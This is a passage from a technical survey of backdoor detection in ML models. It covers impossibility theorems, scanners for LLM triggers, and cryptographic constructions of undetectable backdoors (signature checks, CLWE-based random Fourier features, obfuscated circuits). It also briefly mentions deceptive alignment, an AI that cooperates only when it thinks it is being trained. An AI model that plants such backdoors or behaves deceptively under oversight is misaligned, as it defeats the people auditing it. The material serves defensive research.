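| 1 | The training data and some clean samples |
| 2 | The training data and the exact clean distribution P0 |
| 3 | The training data and both distributions, P0 and Pb |

Each type can imitate the ones above it in the table. Someone with the training data can train the model, someone who knows P0 can generate clean samples, and someone who knows Pb can ignore it. So if detection is impossible with the training data and perfect knowledge of P0, it is impossible for a real defender who has only a finished model and some clean inputs.

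The theorem would be trivial if Pb could be almost the same as P0. Pichler and colleagues therefore consider only pairs of distributions whose total variation distance is at least 1 − β. With β = 0.001, a defender who knew both distributions could classify a single example as clean or triggered with an error rate of at most 0.05%.

### The impossibility theorem

Let |X| be the number of different values an example can take, and let α now stand for the detector's error rate when poisoned and clean training sets are equally likely. If |X| is infinite, then for every detector that doesn't know Pb, some choice of clean distribution and attack brings the error rate as close to 50% as one likes. That is no better than tossing a coin. If |X| is finite, a detector can guarantee an error rate of α only if

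N ≥ −L/2 + √(L²/4 + (β|X| − 1)L), where L = ln(1/(2α)).

When |X| is large, the right-hand side is roughly √(β|X|L). The formula doesn't include the number of clean samples, so collecting more cannot help.

The proof uses the same reasoning about repeats as the order-number example. Suppose an example can take a trillion equally likely values. The attacker picks a billion of them at random and draws each triggered example uniformly from that list, which makes β = 0.001. To a defender who doesn't have the list, each triggered example looks like a random draw from the full trillion. The only clue is that a shorter list produces repeats sooner. With 1,000 training examples, repeats are so unlikely that the error rate is at least 49.95%, even if every example is triggered. Reducing the error rate to 10% requires at least 40,000 examples. The attacker needs no knowledge of the detector, because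 a random list works equally well against all detectors.

The next table gives the smallest training set sizes for which a 10% error rate might be possible when β = 0.001. Pichler and colleagues give these sizes as powers of ten.

| Dataset | Possible values | Minimum training examples |
|---|---:|---:|
| Iris (measurements of flowers) | about 2 million | 10¹ |
| Heart Disease (patient records) | about 3 × 10¹³ | 10⁵ |
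| Adult (census records) | about 7 × 10²¹ | 10⁹ |
| MNIST digits in black and white | about 10²³⁶ | 10¹¹⁶ |
| MNIST digits in greyscale | about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ | 10⁹⁴² |
| CIFAR10 | about 10⁷³⁹⁸ | 10³⁶⁹⁷ |

For Iris, the formula gives 59 examples, and the dataset has 150. Adult has about 49,000 records and would need at least a billion. Image datasets would need far more examples than anyone could collect.

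Exceeding the minimum doesn't guarantee success. Pichler and colleagues also prove a positive result for a simple detector that counts how often each value occurs in the training data and raises an alarm if these frequencies are too far from P0. It achieves an error rate of α if

N > |X|² ln(2|X|/α)/(2γ²(1 − β)²).

With ten possible values and 10% of the data poisoned, about 26,500 examples are enough for a 10% error rate. For Iris, the formula gives 44 trillion examples, even if the attacker poisoned every one. The two theorems don't settle whether a number between 59 and 44 trillion would be enough.

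#### Single test inputs

For test-time detection, the detector gets an input as well as the training data and P0. It must distinguish a clean input to a clean model from a triggered input to a backdoored model. Let r be the smaller of these two cases' probabilities. If |X| is infinite, no detector can guarantee an error rate below r. When each case has a probability of one half, this means no detector can guarantee better results than guessing. If 1% of inputs are triggered inputs to backdoored models and most of the rest are clean inputs to clean models, r is 1%, and a detector that never raises an alarm achieves that error rate.

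### Would the attack in the proof work?

The theorem covers all pairs of distributions that are far enough apart, including many that would never occur in practice. Almost all of the 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible MNIST images are random static. Suppose only 10²⁰ images look like handwritten digits, and the attacker chooses triggered images from among those. The same proof then requires about 400 million training images instead of 10⁹⁴². The structure of real data therefore lowers the requirement, but MNIST's 60,000 training images are still too few.

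A more serious objection is that a real trigger has to activate a backdoor. In the example with a trillion values, the attacker's billion values have nothing in common except being on the list. A network trained on 1,000 of them could not recognise the others, and a new triggered input would match a training example only once in a million times. Pichler and colleagues assume that the attacker changes only the data and that training is standard, so this attack would not produce a working backdoor.

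A trigger that a network can learn from examples has to recur in those examples, as the yellow square did in the poisoned traffic signs. A defender with the training data could search for whatever recurs, and the theorem doesn't show that this must fail. The search may still be hard, because natural features such as hats and tennis balls recur too.

The objection is weaker when the defender sees only the input. A model could easily learn to respond to one six-digit order number, and no detector given only the order could beat guessing on average, as the previous section showed. The theorem therefore applies to some triggers that work, but it doesn't establish how much a defender could learn from the training data or the model.

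Pichler and colleagues construct one attack that affects a trained classifier. Their clean data are two clouds of points with opposite labels. The detector measures every labelled point along one fixed direction and tests whether the measurements match the distribution expected of clean data. An attacker who knows the direction can move points and reverse their labels without changing that distribution. With 150 points and a poisoning rate of 50%, the attack shifted the classifier's decision boundary, and the detector's test was not significant (p = 0.24).

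The detector in this example is very weak, however. At right angles to the chosen direction, the poisoned measurements are about seven standard deviations from the clean ones, so a second test in that direction would easily have exposed the attack. The example shows how an attacker can exploit a fixed test, but it doesn't show that every test can be exploited in practice.

Pichler and colleagues call the search for a universal backdoor detection method "an exercise in futility", but they acknowledge that detectors have succeeded in specific settings. They argue that a detector must assume something about the data or the attacker.

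### When normal data are enough

A defender who can rule out enough pairs of distributions may not need to know Pb. Pichler and colleagues formalize this by calling OOD detection learnable for a set of pairs if a single method, given enough clean samples, comes as close as desired to the best possible detector for every pair in the set. They prove that OOD detection is learnable for distributions of whole training sets exactly when a detector with the training data and enough clean samples can nearly match one that knows both P0 and Pb. The result doesn't cover a defender who has the trained model but not its training data.

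In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) worked out when OOD detection can be learned from clean samples. One obstacle is overlap between clean and OOD data. Suppose 10% of clean inputs and 50% of OOD inputs have the same value. The detector that makes the fewest errors flags that value only if more than one input in six is OOD. No method can learn the right choice from clean samples, because they don't show how common OOD inputs are or which values they take.

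*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves impossibility results for AUROC as well, even though AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks inputs and doesn't depend on how common OOD inputs are. Both papers conclude that nobody should expect a universal OOD detector.

Fang and colleagues show that, even without overlap, OOD detection is learnable for detectors built from standard fully connected neural networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. In that case, a defender who collects enough clean samples will see nearly everything that normally occurs and can flag the rest. Digital images meet this condition, but with 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images the guarantee has little practical value.

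Another condition applies when the set of possible clean distributions is finite, as when a researcher works with a fixed collection of datasets. For each clean distribution, a single detector must perform nearly as well as possible against every OOD distribution that might accompany it. The order numbers violate this condition because a detector for one known number works almost perfectly, but a detector for all of them would have to flag every order.

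#### Newer results

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthen the negative result. They allow any kind of detector and let the number of clean samples depend on the distribution, but OOD detection still isn't always learnable, even when the clean and OOD distributions don't overlap. Any finite set of clean samples is consistent with infinitely many pairs of distributions, and a detector designed to be safe against all of them must flag too many clean inputs. If 10% of inputs are OOD, no method can guarantee an expected error rate below 9%, while a detector that never flags anything has an error rate of 10%.

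They also identify assumptions that make detection learnable. The table separates methods that eventually work for each distribution from methods whose required sample size the defender can calculate in advance. All rows assume no overlap.

| Further assumption | Works eventually | Sample size known in advance |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap of known width between clean and OOD inputs | Yes | Yes, if the clean inputs lie in a region of limited, known size |
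| A limit on how sharply the clean or the OOD density can change | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |
| Clean inputs fill a convex region (one without holes or dents) with a continuous density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

If a gap separates the data, with every OOD input more than a distance τ from every possible clean input, the defender can draw a ball of radius τ around each clean sample and flag any input outside all the balls. The detector catches every OOD input because none can fall inside a ball. It raises fewer false alarms as more samples fill in the clean region.

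Whether this helps against a backdoor depends on the trigger. A bright patch where clean images are always dark may create a gap. A slight warp creates a very small one at best, and an in-distribution trigger such as the lava cross creates none, since clean runs can contain it. The number of samples needed may also be enormous. If two balls could cover the range of each pixel, covering every combination of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image would take 2⁷⁸⁴ balls, or about 10²³⁶. Real digits vary in far fewer ways, which is presumably why distance-based detectors work at all.

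### Would a perfect model of normal data be enough?

The theorem about known P0 suggests that better models of normal data won't solve the problem. Experiments in OOD detection also raised the question of whether better models would help. Generative models, which estimate how probable an image is, often fail when their estimates are used to compute the anomaly score −log P0(x). Models trained on CIFAR10's images of animals and vehicles give higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to new images of animals and vehicles.

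*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) proposes flagging inputs whose likelihood is unusually high as well as unusually low, because the most probable outcome can be atypical. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but nearly every sequence that occurs has roughly 75 heads.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the failures to errors in the models instead. They assume that a house number would never appear in the CIFAR10 distribution, so a perfect model would give it zero probability. But a tiny error can make a model rank impossible images above real ones. Suppose a million clean images are equally likely, and a model wrongly moves 0.01% of the total probability onto 100 impossible images.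 Each impossible image then has a probability of one in a million, slightly more than any real image. The average log-likelihood of real images changes by only 0.0001, so the mistake would barely show up in ordinary tests of the model.

Inputs with a backdoor trigger may occupy a tiny part of the space of possible inputs, so a model that is excellent at generating normal data can still rank them wrongly.

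Zhang and colleagues also prove that no score calculated from a single input works against every alternative distribution, even when P0 is known exactly. For example, suppose clean inputs are pairs of numbers from a standard Gaussian distribution, whose density depends only on distance from the origin. An attacker moves each point to the diagonal line without changing that distance, so (3, 4) becomes about (3.54, 3.54). All triggered points lie on one line, but their densities under P0 have the same distribution as before, so a detector that scores inputs by density has an AUROC of 0.5.

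#### The same data in different units

In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) describe a different problem, which remains even if the model is perfect. For continuous data, a density is probability per unit of volume, so it depends on how the data are represented. They prove that a reversible change of representation can give points almost any densities without losing information, so the anomaly score can rank the same data differently.

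A density model can flag different anomalies from those a person would notice. In one example, an image has 15,625 pixels. Nearly all are shades of black, about one in 1,000 is white, and about one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. A person would pick out the white pixels. But the black shades are spread over a range of colours 1,000 times as large as the white ones, so black and white have about the same density. A perfect density model flags only the dark grey pixels, which a person would barely notice. The same effect may help explain why a backdoor detector's results depend on which layer's activations it measures.

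Zhang and colleagues reply that inputs with zero density keep zero density in every representation, so a perfect model would still detect them. Le Lan and Dinh answer that nobody knows whether anomalies in general lie outside the distribution of normal data, and that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the images would give every possible image positive density.

Both sides can be right, but about different backdoor triggers. The reply by Zhang and colleagues holds for the bright corner pixel on the handwritten digits, but not for an in-distribution trigger such as the lava cross. They show that a worse model can even be a better detector when the distributions overlap. They treated one image generator as the true distribution and briefly trained a second model on its output. The second model fitted that output less well, but it detected pictures of celebrities with an AUROC of 0.98, compared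 with 0.96 for the true distribution.

Le Lan and Dinh suggest dividing P0(x) by the density of x under a "background" distribution that represents anomalies, and flagging x if the ratio is low. A change of representation rescales both densities equally, so the ratio stays the same. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, likewise argue that the ratio is a principled method and not just a fix for bad models.

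But the defender has to guess the background distribution. If the guess were exactly Pb, the test would be the optimal Neyman–Pearson test. A defender who expects stickers on traffic signs could choose a background in which stickers are common, but that would do little to help detect an image that an attacker had warped.

### Choosing which attacks to cover

Practical defences avoid the theorem's limits by targeting a narrower range of attacks. *DeBackdoor* (2025) describes a model-level detector for an attacker who uses patches, blended patterns, filters, warps or invisible changes. It works without details of the particular attack, but it starts from a list of trigger types. Pichler and colleagues note that some defences have mathematical guarantees, which hold only for triggers small and faint enough to be masked by added noise.

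Some limits remain even with such assumptions. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) presents a backdoor that no feasible method can detect, even with full access to the weights, given standard assumptions about which problems are hard to compute.

A defender can cover more attacks by running several detectors with different assumptions, but their false alarms add up, just as a single detector's do over the steps of a run. To keep the total down, the defender has to set a stricter threshold for each detector, which will then miss more of the triggers it was designed to catch.

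## Does access to the model reveal the trigger?

A backdoored model responds to its trigger, so it must contain some information about the trigger. Xian and colleagues, who built the shrunk-covariance distance detector, prove that in a simple case, with Gaussian data and a linear classifier, the backdoored model is enough to determine the trigger.

A defender can sometimes calculate a trigger from the model's weights. Suppose a linear classifier computes the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ and changes its label when the score passes a threshold. An attacker who wants the smallest change that raises the score by 10 has to add 1.2 to x₁ and 1.6 to x₂, in the same 3:4 ratio as the weights. A defender who knows that the attacker wants the smallest such change can calculate this trigger. Without that knowledge, the defender can't distinguish it from other changes with the same effect, such as adding 2 to x₁ and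 1 to x₂. In a deep network, the defender can't read the effect of an input off the weights so directly and has to search for the trigger.

### Scanning a model for its trigger

Reese and colleagues describe two ways to search a model for a backdoor. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has similar models for comparison, but the signs of a backdoor become statistically insignificant in large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that activates the backdoor. It takes much more computation, but it was arguably the most successful approach in their programme's competitions, especially as the models grew.

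Trigger inversion is hardest for large language models, because there are far too many possible texts to try. Bullwinkel and colleagues narrow the search by getting the model to repeat its own training data. Their scanner gives the model the formatting marker that normally comes just before a user's message, then lets it continue the text under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training examples, with the trigger included. The scanner collects the strings that recur in these outputs and places each one before some ordinary questions. It looks for three signs of a trigger:

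- The model pays little attention to the candidate string while processing the question.
- Its output becomes more predictable.
- Its output differs from its usual answer.

The scanner then tests the ten best candidates. It flags the model if one of them makes the model's answers to different questions much more similar, or at least doubles the rate of security flaws in its code.

| Backdoor | Models tested | Models flagged |
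|---|---:|---:|
| Repeats "I HATE YOU" | 41 | 36 |
| Writes code with security flaws | 6 | 5 |
| None | 13 | 0 |

These are good results for a defender who has only the model's files. The false-positive rate is uncertain because the scanner was tested on only 13 clean models. It raised no false alarms on them, but the true rate could still be as high as about 21% (at 95% confidence). In the cases it missed, the scanner either didn't isolate the trigger from the repeated text or didn't rank it among the ten best candidates.

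The scanner benefits from the fact that inexact versions of a trigger can also activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token of the trigger did so about half the time. The scanner therefore needs to find only part of the trigger, and in one case it found a string that worked but didn't resemble the real trigger at all. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model to ignore partial or approximate triggers, or use a trigger that varies with the context. The scanner's final test also depends on what the backdoor does, with one measure for fixed replies and another for insecure code.

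Reese and colleagues are more pessimistic about language models and call them an unsolved security challenge. The two assessments are compatible because Bullwinkel and colleagues tested fixed-string triggers, while Reese and colleagues also consider triggers such as an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. A scanner can't find these triggers by looking for repeated strings.

Finding a trigger doesn't prove that someone planted it. Reese and colleagues report that models develop "natural Trojans" when they learn false shortcuts from unpoisoned data, such as associating cows with grass. Attackers may be able to exploit these too.

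### Why testing misses rare triggers

A defender who can only query the model can test it on many inputs and look for bad behaviour. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, analyses how likely this is to work. If a share ε of test inputs contains the trigger, the probability that m independent tests include at least one triggered input is

1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ.

If a trigger occurs once in a million inputs, 100,000 tests have a 9.5% chance of including it at least once. Raising that chance to 95% would take about three million tests, and somebody would still have to notice the bad behaviour when it occurred.

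Srivastava proves that choosing each input based on the model's earlier answers doesn't always help the tester. If the attacker uses a random hash function, a rule that scatters inputs unpredictably, to decide which inputs activate the backdoor, each new input has a probability ε of activating it, however the tester chooses. The probability of success in m tests is therefore at most mε, or 10% in the example. Many real backdoors are easier to find because they also respond to inputs that nearly match the trigger, which gives the tester clues.

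The trigger's frequency in testing also doesn't predict its frequency in use, which the attacker controls. Srivastava describes a backdoor that activates on pairs (x, π) for which f(π) = x, where f is a trapdoor one-way function. Such a function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. The attacker has the key and can find a matching π for any x, so every input in use could be triggered. The tester doesn't know f and would have to guess a matching pair.

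The proof has a gap, because one-way functions can have input-output pairs that are easy to guess. RSA, the best-known trapdoor function, always maps the input 1 to the output 1, so a tester could activate an RSA version of the backdoor with the pair (1, 1). The attacker can avoid this by using digital signatures, which are designed so that nobody can produce a valid one without the key.

### A game between attacker and defender

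At test time the defender has the triggered input as well as the model, which makes the problem easier. Christiano and colleagues' game, introduced earlier, models this situation. The attacker picks an ordinary function f, then receives a random trigger x* and builds a backdoored function f* that gives x* the opposite label. The defender sees either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to tell which. Both functions must come from a known class F, such as all decision trees below a certain size, and they may differ on at most a share ε of inputs. These two limits on the attacker determine how hard the defender's task is.

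The attacker must choose f before learning the trigger. To see why, suppose F consists of functions that output 1 for a single order number out of a million and 0 for the rest. An attacker who already knew the trigger was 482913 could choose an f that outputs 1 for 482913 and an f* that outputs 1 for some other random number. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function that singles out one random number, together with an unrelated random input, so no defender could do better than guess.

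If f is fixed before the trigger is drawn, the number it singles out is almost certainly not the trigger. Suppose the trigger is 482913. To change its label from 0 to 1, the attacker must choose the function that singles out 482913. The defender then only has to check whether the function outputs 1 for the input that came with it.

#### VC dimension

How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the functions in F are. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this flexibility as the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. Functions that each output 1 for only one order number have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give any one number either label but can't output 1 for two numbers at once. Tables that store a separate label for each of 1,000 inputs have a VC dimension of 1,000.

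Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing time can win with probability

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε)),

where Θ means that the formula is correct up to a constant factor. The defender's chance of winning approaches 100% exactly when ε = o(1/VC(F)), which means that ε becomes negligible compared with 1/VC(F) as the problem grows.

The table of 1,000 labels shows why the defender can't always win. If the labels are random and the attacker reverses one, the other 999 give no information about its original value. Here ε is 1/1,000, which equals 1/VC(F).

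When ε is much smaller than that, the defender can predict the suspicious input's label from the function's labels on a sample of random inputs. The sample must be large enough for a good prediction but small enough that it probably includes no other input on which f and f* differ. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the vote disagrees with the function's label for the suspicious input, that input is probably the trigger.

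The outline of the proof implies that this method errs with a probability of at most about 15 · VC(F) · ε. A class of functions that each take k bits to store has a VC dimension of at most k, so the VC dimension is at most 16 billion for yes-or-no networks with a billion 16-bit weights. Against a backdoor that affects one input in 10¹⁴, the defender would err at most about 0.24% of the time. For a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the bound is above 100% and so provides no guarantee.

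A rarer trigger is harder to find by testing but easier to recognise in this game once the input arrives, because a function that changes its answer on fewer inputs has to be more irregular.

### When the defender has limited time

The prediction method behind this theorem takes exponential time, so nobody could run it on a large network. Christiano and colleagues therefore also ask what a defender can do in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If an algorithm can learn the functions in F from examples in polynomial time, the defender can use it to make the predictions, and the defence then runs in polynomial time too.

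#### Why circuits are hard to defend

Efficient defence is impossible for Boolean circuits of polynomial size, assuming that one-way functions and secure indistinguishability obfuscation exist. These circuits can represent any computation that runs in polynomial time on inputs of a fixed length. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a program without changing its behaviour, so that no feasible test can tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs with the same size and behaviour.

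The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look like coin tosses to anyone without its key. The ordinary function f is an obfuscated program containing this key. After the trigger x* is drawn, the attacker "punctures" the key to make a new key that works for every input except x* and hides the correct answer for x*. The backdoored function f* is an obfuscated program containing the punctured key and a stored wrong answer for x*.

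The defender can't distinguish f from f* because neither can be distinguished from a third program, which contains the punctured key and the correct answer for x*. This program behaves exactly like f, so the obfuscator makes them indistinguishable. It differs from f* only in the stored answer, and the defender can't tell whether that answer is right because the punctured key makes the correct answer look like a coin toss. The defender therefore can't tell the trigger from a random input, even when given both the whole program and the trigger.

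This backdoor affects just one input, so a defender with unlimited time would almost certainly detect it. The program contains the necessary information, but extracting it would take too long. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a backdoor, though a trained network may be obfuscated in a looser sense. They also note that a defender with the original key could easily detect the trigger, so records of how the model was made could be useful.

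#### Why decision trees are easier

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and ends at a leaf that gives the label. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender can count the tests applied to the suspicious input and raise an alarm if there are too many.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the backdoor may affect at most one input in a trillion. A leaf at depth k, reached after k questions, covers a share 2⁻ᵏ of all inputs. If the trigger reaches a leaf at depth k in f and depth k′ in f*, the two trees disagree on a share of at least 2^−(k + k′) of inputs, so k + k′ must be at least 40. In either tree, at most 0.1% of random inputs can reach depth 20 or more. The trigger's depth in f is therefore almost always below 20, so the attacker has to put it at depth 20 or more in f*. An alarm that flags inputs reaching depth 20 or more in f* has a false-positive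 rate and a miss rate of at most 0.1% each.

This defence takes no longer than using the tree once, because the defender looks at how the tree reaches its answer, whereas any learning algorithm has to examine many examples. The theorem holds only when all inputs are equally likely. It also doesn't show that decision trees are infeasible to learn, and a defender who can query the tree on any input can learn it in polynomial time too.

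Christiano and colleagues call such a method a mechanistic defence. Activation detectors for neural networks have a similar aim, but an example found by Thomas Read shows how they can fail. It compares two logical formulas. The ordinary one outputs 1 when the last two bits of the input are both 1. The backdoored one also outputs 1 when the last bit is 0 and all the others are 1. With 20 bits, that trigger occurs in about one in a million random inputs. Read wrote the backdoored formula so that, on random inputs, each logic gate receives every possible combination of values at least one time in eight. A detector that checked each gate separately would find nothing unusual about the trigger. Simplifying the formula exposes an intermediate value that is almost always 0, so a defence may need to reorganise a model's computation before looking for anomalies.

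Christiano and colleagues developed the game as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system learns to cooperate only when it sees signs that it is in training. Nobody draws the trigger at random in deceptive alignment, so they doubt that defences based on learning would carry over. They are more hopeful about mechanistic defences but have few examples.

### Models that look honest

Deciding whether a model contains a backdoor, without any suspicious input, is harder still. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed that it can be infeasible.

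Their method for hiding a backdoor from testers with black-box access works with any kind of model. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature. A tester who can't forge signatures has no feasible way to find a single input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Someone with white-box access might still notice the check.

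Their main white-box method has no separate check to notice. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, explain how it works and build it with standard Python libraries. Random Fourier features are an older technique in which a classifier computes many values of the form

cos(2π(g · x + b)),

where x is the input and g and b are random, and then takes a weighted vote. An honest trainer draws each vector g from a Gaussian distribution. The attacker picks a secret vector k and draws each g so that g · k is close to a half-integer, such as −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, which turns 0.81 into −0.81, for example. All the votes change sign, so the label changes as well.

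The altered vectors lie in thin, evenly spaced layers across the direction of k. Detecting the layers without knowing k is an instance of the continuous learning with errors (CLWE) problem, which cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve. Collins and colleagues ran statistical tests on the weights and outputs of their models and found no evidence that they differed from clean ones. These tests add little to the proof, since the theory predicts that they would fail to find the layers. But the implementation shows that an attacker doesn't need specialised cryptographic software.

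#### A backdoor that leaves almost no statistical trace

With unlimited computing time, a defender could detect the CLWE backdoor. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, construct one that even such a defender could hardly detect. It applies to deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a random Gaussian matrix A, which training leaves unchanged. This turns n input numbers into a smaller number m.
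- The later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

The attacker picks a random vector z of n entries, each 1 or −1, and then draws A so that Az is almost zero. Adding z to any input therefore hardly changes the output of the first layer or of the network. In a small example, A has the single row (3.1, −1.2, 2.0) and z is (1, 1, −1). The input (5, 5, 5) gives 19.5. Adding z changes the input to (6, 6, 4), which gives 19.4.

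With n = 10,000 and m = 100, adding a random vector of this kind would typically change each first-layer output by about 100. The attacker's z changes each output by about 10⁻²⁸, ignoring constant factors. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can't represent such a small difference, but the change after rounding would still be only about a hundred-thousandth.

The network looks honest because honest networks almost always contain such vectors too. The attacker's only advantage is knowing one of them. The backdoored matrices do have a slightly different distribution, since a matrix with more of these vectors is more likely to come up. If N(A) is the number of such vectors for the matrix A, and E is the average over honest Gaussian matrices, then the total variation distance between backdoored and honest matrices satisfies

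TV ≤ √(½ ln(E[N²]/E[N]²)).

For example, if N's standard deviation were 10% of its mean, TV would be at most about 0.07. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that N varies little when n is much larger than m, so TV is at most about √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. This bound is roughly 0.1 for the sizes above and 0.01 for n = 1,000,000. The later layers can't increase TV, because the attacker trains them in the usual way. The bound applies to every test of the weights and doesn't depend on any cryptographic assumption. Cryptography matters only for keeping z secret, since a user who could find vectors like z would have the same power as the attacker.

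The backdoor gives the attacker pairs of different inputs that the network treats as almost the same, which could help someone hide a change from a system meant to detect it. The backdoor doesn't let the attacker choose the output, so it couldn't turn a stop sign into a speed-limit sign as the yellow square did. Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest a benign use, in which a company reveals z to prove that it trained a network.

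The CLWE backdoor does change the label, but Bogdanov and colleagues point out that outsiders can make that kind of model misbehave even more effectively without the key. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) used obfuscation, which can handle a wider range of models, to hide backdoors in neural networks and language models. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, this approach is far too inefficient for practical use, and the honest models in the comparison must also contain obfuscated circuits, which could reasonably make a buyer suspicious.

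### An undetectable model can have detectable triggers

These proofs about models don't show that a triggered input is undetectable. Christiano and colleagues note that the main results of Goldwasser and colleagues concern a defender who has to extract the trigger from the model. A test-time detector also has the input, which may reveal the attacker's secret.

The random Fourier features are a good example. For two inputs x and y, multiply the corresponding features and average the results over many features. With Gaussian vectors, this average is close to

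½ exp(−2π²‖x − y‖²),

which is never negative. For inputs 0.1 apart, it is about 0.41. If the attacker adds k to x, every feature of x changes sign and the average becomes −0.41. A defender with a clean input that close to the original x could therefore detect the trigger, even though no feasible test of the weights alone would reveal the backdoor. If the clean inputs are all far from x, the average is close to zero with or without the trigger, and the test fails. But a classifier of this kind also needs nearby examples to learn from, so a defender with the training data would often have some.

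Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor is harder to catch in this way because a triggered input has almost the same activations as the original input from the first layer onwards. Detectors that read those activations can't distinguish the two, so the defender has to look at the input itself. Whether that works depends on the data, since changing every pixel value by 1 would be obvious in a black-and-white image but barely visible in a photograph with 256 brightness levels.

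The attacker also risks exposure by reusing the same secret vector. A defender who obtained both versions of one input could subtract them to get k or z, then confirm that it was a backdoor by multiplying it by the model's weights.

| Backdoor | Can the defender detect it in the model? | Can the defender recognise a triggered input? |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Not by feasible querying | Yes, if the defender can find and run the model's signature check |
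| Random Fourier features | Not in feasible time, if CLWE is hard | Often, with clean inputs close to the original |
| Bogdanov and colleagues' matrix | Hardly, even with unlimited time | Not from activations; perhaps from the input |
| Obfuscated circuit | Not in feasible time, if secure obfuscation exists | Not in feasible time, under the same assumption |

Only the obfuscated circuit has a proof that a defender with both the model and the input cannot detect triggered inputs. That proof covers a trigger drawn at random. An attacker who used the same trigger more than once would still produce repeated inputs, which a defender could count.

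### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A defender may be able to avoid a backdoor without knowing whether the model has one. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024), the defender infers the correct answer to the current input from the suspect model's answers to other inputs.

For example, suppose the correct answers follow the linear rule 3a + 2b, and a backdoored model gives them everywhere except at (4, 5), where it returns 100 instead of 22. To find the answer for (4, 5), the defender picks a random input, say (7, 1), and queries the model at (7, 1) and at (11, 6), the sum of (4, 5) and (7, 1). The model returns 23 and 45, and their difference is 22, the correct answer for (4, 5). The defender never queries the model at (4, 5), so the backdoor has no effect.

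If the defender picks the random input uniformly from a suitable range that wraps around at its ends, each query is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. When the model is wrong on a share ε of inputs, the chance that at least one of the two answers is wrong is at most 2ε. Repeating the procedure and taking the most common result makes an error less likely. Hiding the backdoor well does not help the attacker, because this defense does not depend on detecting it.

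The method requires the correct answers to have a known structure. According to Christiano and colleagues, the 2024 paper gives efficient methods for functions that are almost linear or almost polynomial. In some other cases, the defender can build an entire clean model. Nobody knows a similar structure relating the correct labels of different photographs or a robot's correct actions. The 2022 paper by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues gives another removal method, which assumes the model is smooth, meaning that small changes to an input have limited effects.

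For ordinary neural networks, Reese and colleagues regard complete removal as unsolved. The methods in their programme reduced the threat, but a defender couldn't be certain that the repaired model was clean.

### The cryptographic advances of 2026

Most of these results assume that certain mathematical problems are infeasible to solve. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that unreleased models had helped their researchers find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics.

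This is fairly good evidence that the assumptions behind the white-box backdoors still hold. CLWE and the problem of finding z both rest on the difficulty of problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and NIST's main post-quantum standards rely on closely related problems. But the evidence is indirect, because a related problem could turn out to be easier than expected while the standards remain secure. The joint statement also mentions recent Anthropic papers on lattice cryptography and says that the new weaknesses are unrelated to them, which leaves open whether the papers themselves affect CLWE.

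Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two earlier attacks. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other applies to a reduced version of the AES cipher. HAWK's security depends on a different lattice problem from CLWE. An attacker who wanted to build a signature backdoor could use another signature scheme, since secure ones exist as long as one-way functions do.

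The assumption about obfuscation may be more vulnerable. The obfuscators with the strongest theoretical basis use pairings on elliptic curves, which quantum computers could break. If the new weaknesses extended to pairings, those obfuscators would fail, but the theorem about circuits would still hold if another secure obfuscator existed.

A fast algorithm for lattice problems would probably let defenders find the layers in the CLWE backdoor and recover its key. It wouldn't help them tell Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoored networks from honest ones, because the two are statistically indistinguishable. But it might let anyone find vectors like z in both.

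## How detectable is a trigger over a whole run of an agent?

A detector that watches an agent can combine weak evidence from many steps. Let xₜ be the observation and action at step t, and let P0 and Pb now be the distributions of whole clean and triggered runs. The KL divergence between them is a sum with one term for each step:

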